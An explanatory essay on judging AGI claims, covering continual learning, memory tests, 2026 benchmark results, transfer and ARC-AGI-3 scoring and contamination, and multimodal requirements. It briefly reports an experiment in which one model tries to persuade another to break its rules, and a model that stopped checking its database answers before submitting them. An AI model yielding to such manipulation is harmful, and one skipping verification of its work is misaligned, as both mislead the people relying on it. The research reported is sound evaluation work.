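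The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys an old skill. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small neural networks in 1989. A model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens.

In a simple example, a café uses a model to predict the price of a drink by adding one number for coffee and one for milk. Both numbers start at zero. The café first trains the model on flat whites, which contain both ingredients and cost £4, and training raises the two numbers together until each is 2. Then the café trains it only on black coffee, which costs £3. Black coffee has no milk, so training leaves the milk number at 2 and raises the coffee number to 3. The model now prices black coffee correctly, but it prices a flat white at £5 instead of £4.

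The model could have fit both prices by setting coffee to 3 and milk to 1. Training didn't find these values because the second round included no flat whites, so no example showed that the model now got their price wrong. A language model has billions of weights, many of which contribute to many skills, so training it on contract law can damage its French in much the same way.

Kriuk sorts the main remedies into three groups. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, as the café could do by showing the model a few flat whites. Regularisation penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. Other methods add new weights for the new task and protect the existing ones. One popular version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, and adds that turning the cookbook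 into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them.

Kriuk adds that these methods usually assume somebody will tell the system when one task ends and another begins. After deployment, usually nobody does.

### Where a system can keep what it learns

A deployed system includes more than the model, and several of its parts can store what the system learns. Suppose an assistant discovers that a company's accounting software accepts only dates with the day before the month.

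| Place | How the lesson gets there | How the system can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model on corrected entries | Later training overwrites it |
| Context | The correction stays in the current conversation | The session ends, or the conversation grows too long |
| Memory files | The assistant writes "day before month" in its notes | It fails to look up the note, or the note goes out of date |
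| Tools | The assistant writes a small program that converts dates | The accounts software changes and the program breaks |
| Harness | A developer or the assistant adds a date check before each entry | An update removes the check |

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built by more than 50 professionals, covers all of these places with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the harness keeps outside them, and e for the new experience. U is whatever procedure turns experience into a change. Under this formula, a system with frozen weights can still learn, because s can change. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), researchers used to assume that capability resided in the weights, but many now include the harness.

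Context and memory files are less distinct than they appear in the table. In-context learning disappears with the input, so by itself it is not continual. But if the harness saves a conversation and puts it back into the model's input a week later, the conversation works as a memory file. Several experiments described below did this under the name "in-context learning".

### Two criteria, and one case

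One criterion for continual learning requires only that experience produce a lasting improvement in the system's behaviour. A stricter criterion also requires a change in the model itself.

Suppose an accountancy firm uses an assistant that keeps a notes file. On 2 March a client, Mrs Adeyemi, tells the assistant that she wants figures in euros, short emails and no phone calls before ten, and it saves this in the file. On 2 April an accountant opens a new session and asks the assistant to email Mrs Adeyemi the quarterly totals and propose a call. The software running the assistant loads the notes, and the assistant writes a three-sentence email with the totals in euros and a suggested call at eleven.

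The assistant has learned by the behavioural criterion, because what happened in March changed what it did in April without a reminder. *Continual Learning Exam* accepts updates to the weights, the harness or both, as long as they improve later work and preserve useful abilities. Burnell and colleagues also want a system to retain what it learns, regardless of how its memory works.

By the stricter criterion, the assistant has learned nothing, because the model that wrote the April email was identical to the one that took the notes. If someone deleted the file, its earlier behavior would return. Transformer takes this view, describing learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. It compares Claude's stored chat information to the tattoos of Leonard, the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and has to check his notes.

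The essay *Continual Learning*, a response to the Hendrycks list, raises a better objection to the notes. It argues that storing an experience is different from learning from it, which involves generalising and adapting. A human assistant who had looked after 200 clients would start to guess what the next one wanted. Reading Mrs Adeyemi's preferences back from a file doesn't show that a system can make such guesses.

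An evaluator can check whether an assistant has learned from earlier clients by introducing a new one and seeing whether its first guesses have improved. This tests how the assistant uses its experience, regardless of where that experience is stored. Even a notes file could contain a general lesson, such as "clients in Dublin usually want euros".

A change in the weights does not guarantee lasting learning either. In one method, in-place test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights for each input and then resets them before the next. It would pass a test that only required its weights to change, but it could not later recall who Mrs Adeyemi was. Testing behaviour is also more practical, because outsiders often cannot inspect a commercial system's weights, but anyone with access can check how it behaves a month later.

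The behavioural criterion is therefore better for judging a system, provided that the evaluator tests for more than recall. It also fits the principle behind most of the definitions, that AGI is about what a system can do.

### The tests that GPT-4 and GPT-5 failed

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a test much like the case of Mrs Adeyemi. The evaluator tells the system some preferences, such as always using the Oxford comma, or corrects a fact about the user, such as their weight. After what they call a week's worth of experiences, the evaluator asks for a piece of writing or a body-mass calculation, and the system has to apply the earlier preferences or correction without being reminded. The test is worth one of the ten points for long-term memory storage.

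Most of the other storage tests use a delay of 48 hours' worth of experiences:

- For associative memory, the system learns the names that go with faces, voices or cartoon aliens. It also learns a procedure, such as an invented cipher, and has to carry it out when it hears the cipher's name.
- For meaningful memory, it reads a new 3,000-word story or watches a film and then answers questions about the plot and the characters' motives. It also has to recall what it discussed with the user, and in what order.
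- For verbatim memory, it reproduces a phone number, a limerick or a circuit diagram. Given a list of 10 to 20 words, it has to name at least 90 per cent of them, and at least 90 per cent of the words it names have to have been on the list.

In every test, the retest has to take place in a new session so that the system can't reread the lesson in its context, and the evaluator has to disable external tools such as internet search.

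GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 10. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so its score did not reflect general weakness. The zeros follow almost directly from the rules. A new session empties the context, the weights have not changed since release, and the model has no access to an outside store of notes, so it has nowhere to keep the cipher or the limerick.

The score of zero fairly describes the model alone, but it is much less informative about a product with a memory feature. The rule against external tools gives internet search as its example, and a file of an assistant's own notes is not obviously the same kind of tool. Another evaluator could interpret the rule as allowing the notes and give the same model several points. *Continual Learning* also criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues for explaining little about how they scored individual abilities.

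### Long context and retrieval as substitutes for memory

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude such aids because, they argue, a very long context is an inefficient substitute for memory and takes a lot of computation. The more material the context contains, the harder it is for the model to attend to the right part. A job that takes weeks will also eventually produce more history than the context can hold.

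They make a different complaint about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a database and adds what it finds to the model's input. RAG covers for unreliable recall, but it can also hide what they consider a worse problem, the lack of a memory that grows with the system's private experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that keeps adjusting the model's weights. They warn that anyone who mistakes the workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

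The reply is that a system's memory is part of the system. Burnell and colleagues, who favour testing whole systems, point out that the brain has modules too. An article in Transformer takes the other side, but its account of the brain supports their case. It says the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like a neural network in training. If people keep new memories in a separate store, building a machine that does the same is hardly cheating.

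*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a system can learn through its memory while its base model stays unchanged. Besides adding notes, the system would have to resolve contradictions among them and refine its strategies. The paper also observes that continual fine-tuning (further training of the weights) has no reliable way to undo a mistake, whereas a wrong note is easier to delete.

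Much of this dispute can be tested. If long context is too clumsy for a job that lasts a month, a system that relies on it will do badly in the fourth week, and a long enough test will show this. If the system does well, the remaining objection is that long context is expensive to run. Burnell and colleagues concede that tools can spoil a memory test, since a system that looks up a historical date has shown only that it can search. But this is less of a worry for newly taught, private material, such as Mrs Adeyemi's preferences, which no website lists.

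Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the model's own score is useful for diagnosis, because it shows how much the product depends on its notes. An evaluator should run the storage tests with the built-in memory on and with it off, and report both results. Evaluators should judge the system people use by its score with memory on.

### Is continual learning the decisive gap?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the lack of continual learning in language models was a "huge huge problem". As Transformer reports, he considered it a major bottleneck to general intelligence and did not expect anyone to solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on Patel's podcast later that year. Demis Hassabis also named continual learning in 2025 as one of the abilities AI systems still lacked.

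People at Anthropic were more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Others doubted that continual learning mattered so much. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that developers only had to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that language models could transform the world without it. He may be right, but a system can do that without being AGI.

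Not all the forecasters said what would count as a solution. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said in the Transformer article that a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the new information without overwriting the old. He thought Nested Learning, a Google design from November 2025 in which some weights change quickly and others slowly, probably just made a model "forget a little bit less".

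*Continual Learning* argued that nobody could forecast the solution, because a score of zero gives no trend to extend. That argument is weaker now because researchers published several tests during 2026 on which systems score well above zero and well below the maximum. Most of these tests allow the system to keep notes.

### What the 2026 experiments found

Measuring learning is harder than measuring success, because a strong system may do well on the last task simply because it would have done well on any of them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh every time. They then calculate

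gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent, because it improved by 15 of a possible 60 points.

Their benchmark covers six fields, including software, disease outbreaks and poker. Each has hidden regularities that a system can discover only by working in that field. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent price formats. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned is no longer true.

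The best gain was 25.4 per cent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in its context. Most of the dedicated memory products did worse than this simple method, and the most expensive of them, ACE, gained only 8.6 per cent with GPT-5.4. Asawa and colleagues also distinguished adapting to new conditions from carrying old knowledge into them. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history both carried over almost no old knowledge. They improved while conditions stayed the same but lost most of the benefit when conditions changed. No system in the study updated its weights.

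*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, while updating its weights. The model faced 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20. In each one, it had to follow a set of complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, and the attacker adapted as the defender improved. Training continued in the background, and the updated weights went into use while the model was still working.

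The model initially followed the rules 27.2 per cent of the time. With the best training method, this rose to 75.2 per cent across all five blocks. When the researchers instead gave the model examples from past scenarios in its context, it finished at 24.1 per cent, slightly below its starting rate. To measure forgetting, they took the model's best score on each earlier block, subtracted its final score on that block, and averaged the differences. Forgetting was 4.2 percentage points with weight updates and 8.9 with examples in context.

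These figures suggest that changing the weights is not always the riskier choice. But all five blocks contained the same kind of task, so the 4.2 points do not show whether the model became worse at arithmetic or French while it learned to resist manipulation.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, got nearly the opposite result in November. They gave another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four environments: a code library, a set of office-style apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. They scored the model on each task before letting it learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

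| What could change | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights only, best method | 37.0% |
| Context only, best method | 49.4% |
| Both, best combination | 51.6% |

The tasks may explain the difference. Much of what helps a model work in a code library or an app is factual knowledge, such as where a file is or which command moves a photo, and the model can read this in its record of earlier attempts. Resisting a persistent manipulator is more like a habit, which may be harder to learn by reading examples.

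The model with a record of past attempts also increasingly submitted answers to the database tasks without first running a query to check them. Adding weight updates restored much of this checking. Each task appeared only once in the sequence, so the success rates do not measure forgetting.

Tablan and colleagues measured retention more directly. They had a frozen model try 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank four times each, completing the whole set before starting again. After each conversation, the model wrote a short rule for its memory. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model with the bank's policy documents but no memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the model without memory, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the model without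 memory never solved.

When the model received only pass-or-fail feedback, a task it had solved in one round had a 0.88 chance of being solved again in the next. The larger improvement is less impressive because a model that has seen the correct actions for a task can repeat them when the task comes back. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

One of their results bears on the stricter criterion. They gave Mistral Large the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, and its success rate rose by 22 percentage points. Claude gained about 7 points from Mistral's memory. Because what these systems had learned could be transferred with the memory, it was clearly not in either model.

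However, freezing a model's weights does not prevent forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight learning methods on Qwen3-8B, including some that only rewrite the model's instructions. In one experiment, the researchers updated the model with facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. They scored its answers using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when an answer leaves out correct content or adds wrong content.

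With GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, the score on changed facts rose from 0.18 after the first update to 0.24 after the third, while the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. One of the methods that change the model's weights did worse on unchanged facts, falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. In another experiment, GEPA improved the model's accuracy on finance questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after training moved on to biology. These results show that rewriting instructions can erase an old skill, as changing weights can, although the researchers supplied the training material in stages rather than testing the model in live deployment.

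*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) presents the test closest to ordinary work. It has 120 tasks, each made up of five assignments in the same job, with later assignments drawing on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers. The model's weights stay frozen, but the system can keep notes and skills from one task to the next.

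The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. It received feedback after a failed attempt and had one chance to revise. The scores depend on the difficulty of the work as well as on learning, so a system with perfect memory could still score badly if it was a poor engineer. To pass an assignment, a system has to satisfy every item on a checklist, and if it fails one for good, all the later assignments in that task count as failures.

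As of early December 2026, Douglas's forecast looks wrong. Systems learn after deployment, but they achieve about a quarter of the possible improvement on the test that best isolates learning, and they lose some of what they gain. Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies. Amodei's more modest claim has held up well, since simply saving old attempts and showing them to the model again produced some of the largest improvements. Patel's forecast covers several years, so it is too early to judge.

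### A test protocol

None of these studies does everything a judge needs. Some measure improvement without retesting old skills, and others repeat the same tasks or stay within one kind of work. A judge can combine their methods into a five-step test.

1. **Record the starting point.** Test the system on the material it is about to learn and on a wide range of skills it already has. Set up a second copy that will do all the same work but never receive the lesson.

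2. **Teach.** Use invented material, so that the system can't have met it in training. Include a fact, a procedure, a user's preference and a correction to something taught earlier. Teach some of it in the course of ordinary work, without announcing that it is a lesson. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the system gets no labels or signals to mark where tasks begin and end, nobody resets it, and it keeps learning throughout.

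3. **Delay.** Close the session and give the system other work. Time alone is a poor measure here, because a frozen model that sits idle for a month is in the same state as it was at the start. New notes, new training and a growing history are what put the old lesson at risk. That is presumably why Hendrycks and colleagues specify 48 hours' or a week's worth of experiences. For a system that is supposed to work as an employee, a month's worth would be more informative.

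4. **Retest.** Open a new session and set tasks that need the lesson, without mentioning it. Change the wording, and include some cases that the lesson covers but did not spell out. Check that the system uses the corrected fact and has dropped the old one. Compare its results with those of the untaught copy.

5. **Check old skills.** Repeat the tests from the first step and subtract the new scores from the old ones. Do this for systems with frozen weights as well, since their notes and instructions can also cause forgetting.

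Suppose the taught copy scores 70 out of 100 on an invented bookkeeping procedure after a month of other work, and the untaught copy scores 10. The gain is 60 of a possible 90 points, or 67 per cent. Meanwhile, the taught copy's average across 12 old skills has fallen from 90 to 84. That drop could mean that one skill has collapsed from 90 to 18 while the other 11 are unchanged, so the evaluator should report each skill separately. If the untaught copy has lost the same skill, the damage came from the month's work rather than the lesson.

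The pass mark should be based on the scores of people who have had the same lesson, the same delay and the same access to notes. It should not require perfect retention, because people forget too. The Transformer article gives the example of its writer, who passed calculus 12 years ago and expects to fail it now.

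## Testing for transfer to unfamiliar tasks

Transfer is the ability to apply what was learned on one task to another. An assistant may remember a lesson for a month and still be unable to apply it to any other task. Evaluators can measure transfer by how much practice a system needs on an unfamiliar task.

### Counting practice

Transfer is positive when earlier training makes a new task easier to learn and negative when it makes the task harder. A British driver in France experiences both. Steering and braking skills carry over, but the habit of looking right first makes French roundabouts harder to learn than they would be without it.

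To measure transfer, the evaluator makes two copies of a system and gives only one of them the earlier training. Both copies then practise the new task until they reach a score that the evaluator chose beforehand. The proportion of practice saved is the transfer:

transfer = (practice without earlier training − practice with it) ÷ practice without it

Suppose a travel agency wants its assistant to learn an airline's booking software well enough to get 80 bookings out of 100 right. A copy with no experience of booking software needs 200 practice bookings. A copy that has already learned a hotel's software needs 120, so transfer is (200 − 120) ÷ 200, or 40 per cent. A third copy has learned a rival airline's software, in which the same codes mean different things. It needs 260 practice bookings, so its transfer is minus 30 per cent.

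These figures depend on the target score. If all three copies need 900 bookings to get 95 out of 100 right, the hotel training sped up only the early learning, so an evaluator should report results for at least two targets. The formula also leaves out the earlier training. If the assistant had to make 5,000 hotel bookings first, that training was not worth doing just to save 80 airline bookings.

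A system can also do well on a seemingly new task because its training data covered it. If that data included the airline's manual and thousands of sample bookings, the assistant might reach 80 without any practice. That result would count under the OpenAI Charter's definition, but it is weak evidence that the assistant could learn next year's software, which Shanahan's definition would require.

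Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a large language model is transferring what it learned to an unfamiliar task or whether its training data already covered similar tasks. An evaluator can withhold a lesson about hotels from one copy of the model, but can't produce a copy trained without internet text.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a definition in 2019 that takes earlier training into account. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, as Goldfeder and colleagues quote it, he defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Skill alone is a poor measure on this view, because a developer can produce it by supplying enough data or enough hand-written rules. A simplified version of his formula for one task is:

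efficiency = (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The evaluator then averages the result over all the tasks in the chosen scope. The four terms are:

- Skill is the score that the system reaches.
- Priors are whatever useful knowledge the system has before it starts on the task, whether it came from evolution, a programmer or earlier training.
- Experience is the useful information that the system gets from practising the task.
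- Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice. It is 0 if the test only repeats what the system practised, and it approaches 1 as the practice becomes less of a guide.

In the following example, three systems learn a new card game. All reach a skill of 80, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| System | Priors | Experience | Efficiency |
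|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 40 ÷ 40 = 1 |
| B | 10 | 150 | 40 ÷ 160 = 0.25 |
| C | 150 | 10 | 40 ÷ 160 = 0.25 |

A and B become equally good at the game, but A is four times as efficient because it needed much less practice. C practised this game the least, but its developer had already trained it on many similar card games, which lowers its efficiency score under the formula. An evaluator who counted only the hands each system played would rank C first.

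If a fourth system had practised on the exact hands in the test, its generalization difficulty would be 0, and so would its efficiency, even with a perfect score.

Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly. Chollet's full version measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it, and there is no general method for finding that length. For a commercial language model, outsiders can't even estimate the priors well, because they don't know what the developer trained it on.

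Chollet responded by designing tests that need very little prior knowledge. He created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles depend only on "core knowledge", such as the ideas that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

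### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a third version of its ARC-AGI benchmark in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the small games that replaced the earlier puzzles. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It built the games to measure how far AI systems still are from that standard.

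The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven controls: five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shape the player controls, or what counts as winning. A model's instructions state only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit a move. It has to work out the rules and the goal by trying the controls and seeing what changes.

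The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the other games in the set. As a practical check, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could play both and be no more than half the combined length of two separate programs.

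Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation bases its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games on this test, so a typical person may not be able to solve them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

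The score depends on how many actions a system takes to complete a level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the people who completed a level took a median of 20 actions, a system that takes 40 gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes 200 gets 1 per cent. People who gave up are left out of the median, so they do not lower the standard. A system that beats the median can earn a little extra, up to a cap. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the last is worth five times as much as the first.

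Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. In Chollet's terms, the score depends on experience but not on computation.

ARC-AGI-3 directly measures transfer from the early levels of a game to the later ones. It provides much less evidence about transfer between games, because the designers made the games as different as they could. To isolate transfer within a game, an evaluator could start one copy of a system at level five and another at level one, then compare how many actions each needs to complete level five.

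### GPT-6 Astra's results, and later ones

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, at 0.5 per cent. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent in another harness, the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

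The adapter helps because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the game again. Bigio and Sanders had found this in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when they preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for declaring the AGI era based on the higher figure for Astra. The right figure to use depends on whether the adapter counts as part of the system, but both are far above any score from the spring.

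With the adapter and at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally uses about as many actions as a person does. The foundation had expected models to need many more, even after they learned to win.

Astra's run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the set's 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

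Other companies' models soon got similar results. The highest scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the standard-harness scores for the three later models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Listed | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
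| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. It had warned at the benchmark's launch that scoring close to the maximum would not prove AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is complex and open-ended. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has an end.

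The foundation gave its warning when every leading model was scoring below 1 per cent, so it was not changing the standard because models had met it. Its reason is also sound, because the foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill that a person can acquire, and many of those skills, such as calming an angry customer or running a school, involve people who don't behave the same way twice. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

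### Were the games really new to the models?

Astra's scores are evidence of fast learning only if Astra did not already know how to play games of this kind. Modern models train on so much material that this is hard to be sure of for any test.

The foundation believes that developers' training data, accidentally or deliberately, undermined its first two benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen without anyone seeing the secret test puzzles. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles of the same type, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, and eventually the secret ones are not very different from ones the model has practised.

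The ARC-AGI benchmark stores each colour as a number. The ARC Prize Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of these numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or explaining which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. This strongly suggests that it had trained on ARC-AGI material, though not that it had seen the answers.

Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 raises the same suspicion. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July 2026, far more than earlier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Anthropic had not explained the gain, and described targeted data and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as plausible factors.

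In its March paper, the foundation argued that models reason well only in domains that their training has covered and where they could get exact feedback on their answers. Either Astra had a lot of relevant practice before it was tested on the games, or that account is out of date.

Defenders of these tests reply that evaluators can keep their tasks secret, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, and build new ones. *ARC-AGI-3* has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and mostly work differently, so practising on the public set should help less. The foundation excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100 per cent on those games by replaying human moves.

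The private games come in two sets of 55. The scores for Astra and its rivals come from the semi-private set, which evaluators must send to each company's servers, so there is a small risk of a leak. The foundation keeps the other set for a competition. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that programs in this competition run without access to an outside network. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal. The competition set is more secure, but competitors can design their programs specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so a high score there is weaker evidence of general learning ability.

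Keeping test tasks secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but it can still be trained on similar tasks. Using a task created after the model's training ended doesn't fully solve this either. Bigio and Sanders point out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and the training data could have included a great deal about the original.

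The human testers came from the general public, and many had presumably played video games before. That experience doesn't disqualify them from being intelligent, so it is too strict to require that a test be completely new to a machine. A judge should ask how much relevant practice the system had before the test, which Chollet's term for priors is supposed to capture.

### Evidence that would separate learning from familiarity

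A judge who can't inspect the training data can still look for signs in how a system behaves.

| Check | If the system learns quickly | If it already knows this type of game |
|---|---|---|
| Its first moves | It experiments and makes some mistakes | It heads for the goal almost at once |
| A familiar game with one rule reversed | It notices and recovers within a few moves | It keeps following the old rule |
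| Games built after its training ended, in an unfamiliar style | It does about as well as on older private games | It does much worse |
| Unrelated tests of learning | Its scores rise there too | Its scores rise only on this type of game |

The foundation has the figures for the first check. For each game, it estimates the fewest actions that a player who already knows the rules would need. It also records the fewest that first-time players took on each level. The difference is roughly the number of actions needed to find out how the game works. If a system repeatedly matched the first figure in games it had never seen, it would be skipping this exploration, most likely because it already knew the rules. Astra's lead over the median human does not show that it knew the rules, since the best first-time players also beat the median.

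Some of Astra's behaviour looks like real learning. In a separate setup that let it write and run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It began with a program for finding its way through the maze, then added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened on the screen. A system that had recognised the game from the start would have had less reason to build its model in stages. But these observations cover a few games, and a system could also build a model in stages by assembling familiar parts.

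Familiarity can make scores uneven across games. In one experiment, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each game.

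For the third check, suppose a system scores 95 per cent on the existing private games and 60 per cent on a new set that people find equally hard. That drop would suggest that much of the original score came from familiarity. The comparison is valid only if new human testers confirm that the two sets are equally hard.

Low scores can also mislead, because a system may fail to learn a game that it can't see properly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation disagrees, and cites the 97.1 per cent result as proof that models can read the grids well enough to play. That settles the question for one game, but others may be harder to see. An evaluator could check by asking the system to describe the screen before it makes a move.

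Developers could provide better evidence than any of these checks. They could publish how many game-like tasks they used in training. They could also train two small models, one with those tasks and one without, and count how many actions each needs to learn an unfamiliar game. This would apply the two-copy comparison to pretraining, which outsiders cannot do with a finished model.

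## Deciding whether sight, hearing and a body are required

A system that can't see a game clearly may play it badly even if it learns quickly. That should count against its general intelligence only if the definition requires sight. Many definitions are unclear about this because they require a system to be "multimodal", which can refer to any of four abilities.

### Four meanings of "multimodal"

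Suppose a vet's surgery wants an AI assistant.

| Ability | At the surgery | In the Hendrycks list | In the DeepMind list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting several kinds of input | It reads a dog's notes, looks at an X-ray and listens to a cough | Recognising images, transcribing speech | Visual, auditory and text perception |
| Combining them | It notices that the dog yelps whenever its left paw lands | Cross-modal working memory | Multi-sensory integration |
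| Producing several kinds of output | It draws the injured joint and explains it aloud | Generating images, speaking naturally | Text and speech generation |
| Acting through a body | It bandages the leg | Excluded | Motor control |

A system can accept several kinds of input without combining them. One program might describe a video of the dog in writing, another might transcribe the sound, and a language model might then read both texts. If neither text included the timing, the assistant would miss the connection between the yelp and the paw.

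Hendrycks and colleagues use a task called the dual n-back to test the ability to combine senses. The test-taker follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds at the same time, and reports when the current item in either stream matches the one two steps earlier. The pass mark is 85 per cent. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure every combination of senses. For text, sight and hearing, that means the three pairs and all three together.

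People have no separate sense for text. They read with their eyes, or with their fingers if they use braille, whereas a language model receives the characters directly, in chunks. Burnell and colleagues therefore list text perception separately and say an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

### The most a text-only system can score

A text-only system, which can take in and produce nothing but text, loses all 10 points for visual processing and all 10 for auditory processing on the Hendrycks list. It also loses 8 of the 10 points for working memory: 4 for visual, 2 for auditory and 2 for cross-modal memory. Its highest possible score is therefore:

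100 − 10 − 10 − 8 = 72

The missing 28 points are almost as many as the list gives to general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing together.

A text-only system's maximum score is actually lower, because some items under other headings also need sight. Naming objects in a slideshow, sketching, recalling a film and recalling a diagram are worth one point each. Two of the four points for induction are for puzzles shown as pictures. Without these six points, the maximum is 66. A few other items are arguable, such as the point for using a mouse, which a system might be able to move by typing commands.

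GPT-4 earned none of the 28 points when Hendrycks and colleagues scored it. GPT-5 earned 12: 4 for visual processing, 6 for auditory processing and 2 for working memory. It also earned full marks for mathematics, so a high mathematics score does not guarantee a high score for visual processing.

The DeepMind list has a heading for perception, but Burnell and colleagues say that a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently, though they expect each extra one to bring some benefit. Touch, smell and a sense of temperature would help a system that cooks, for example, but Burnell and colleagues leave these out of the detailed list because their importance for intelligence is unclear. They also note that some machines have a sense people lack, lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

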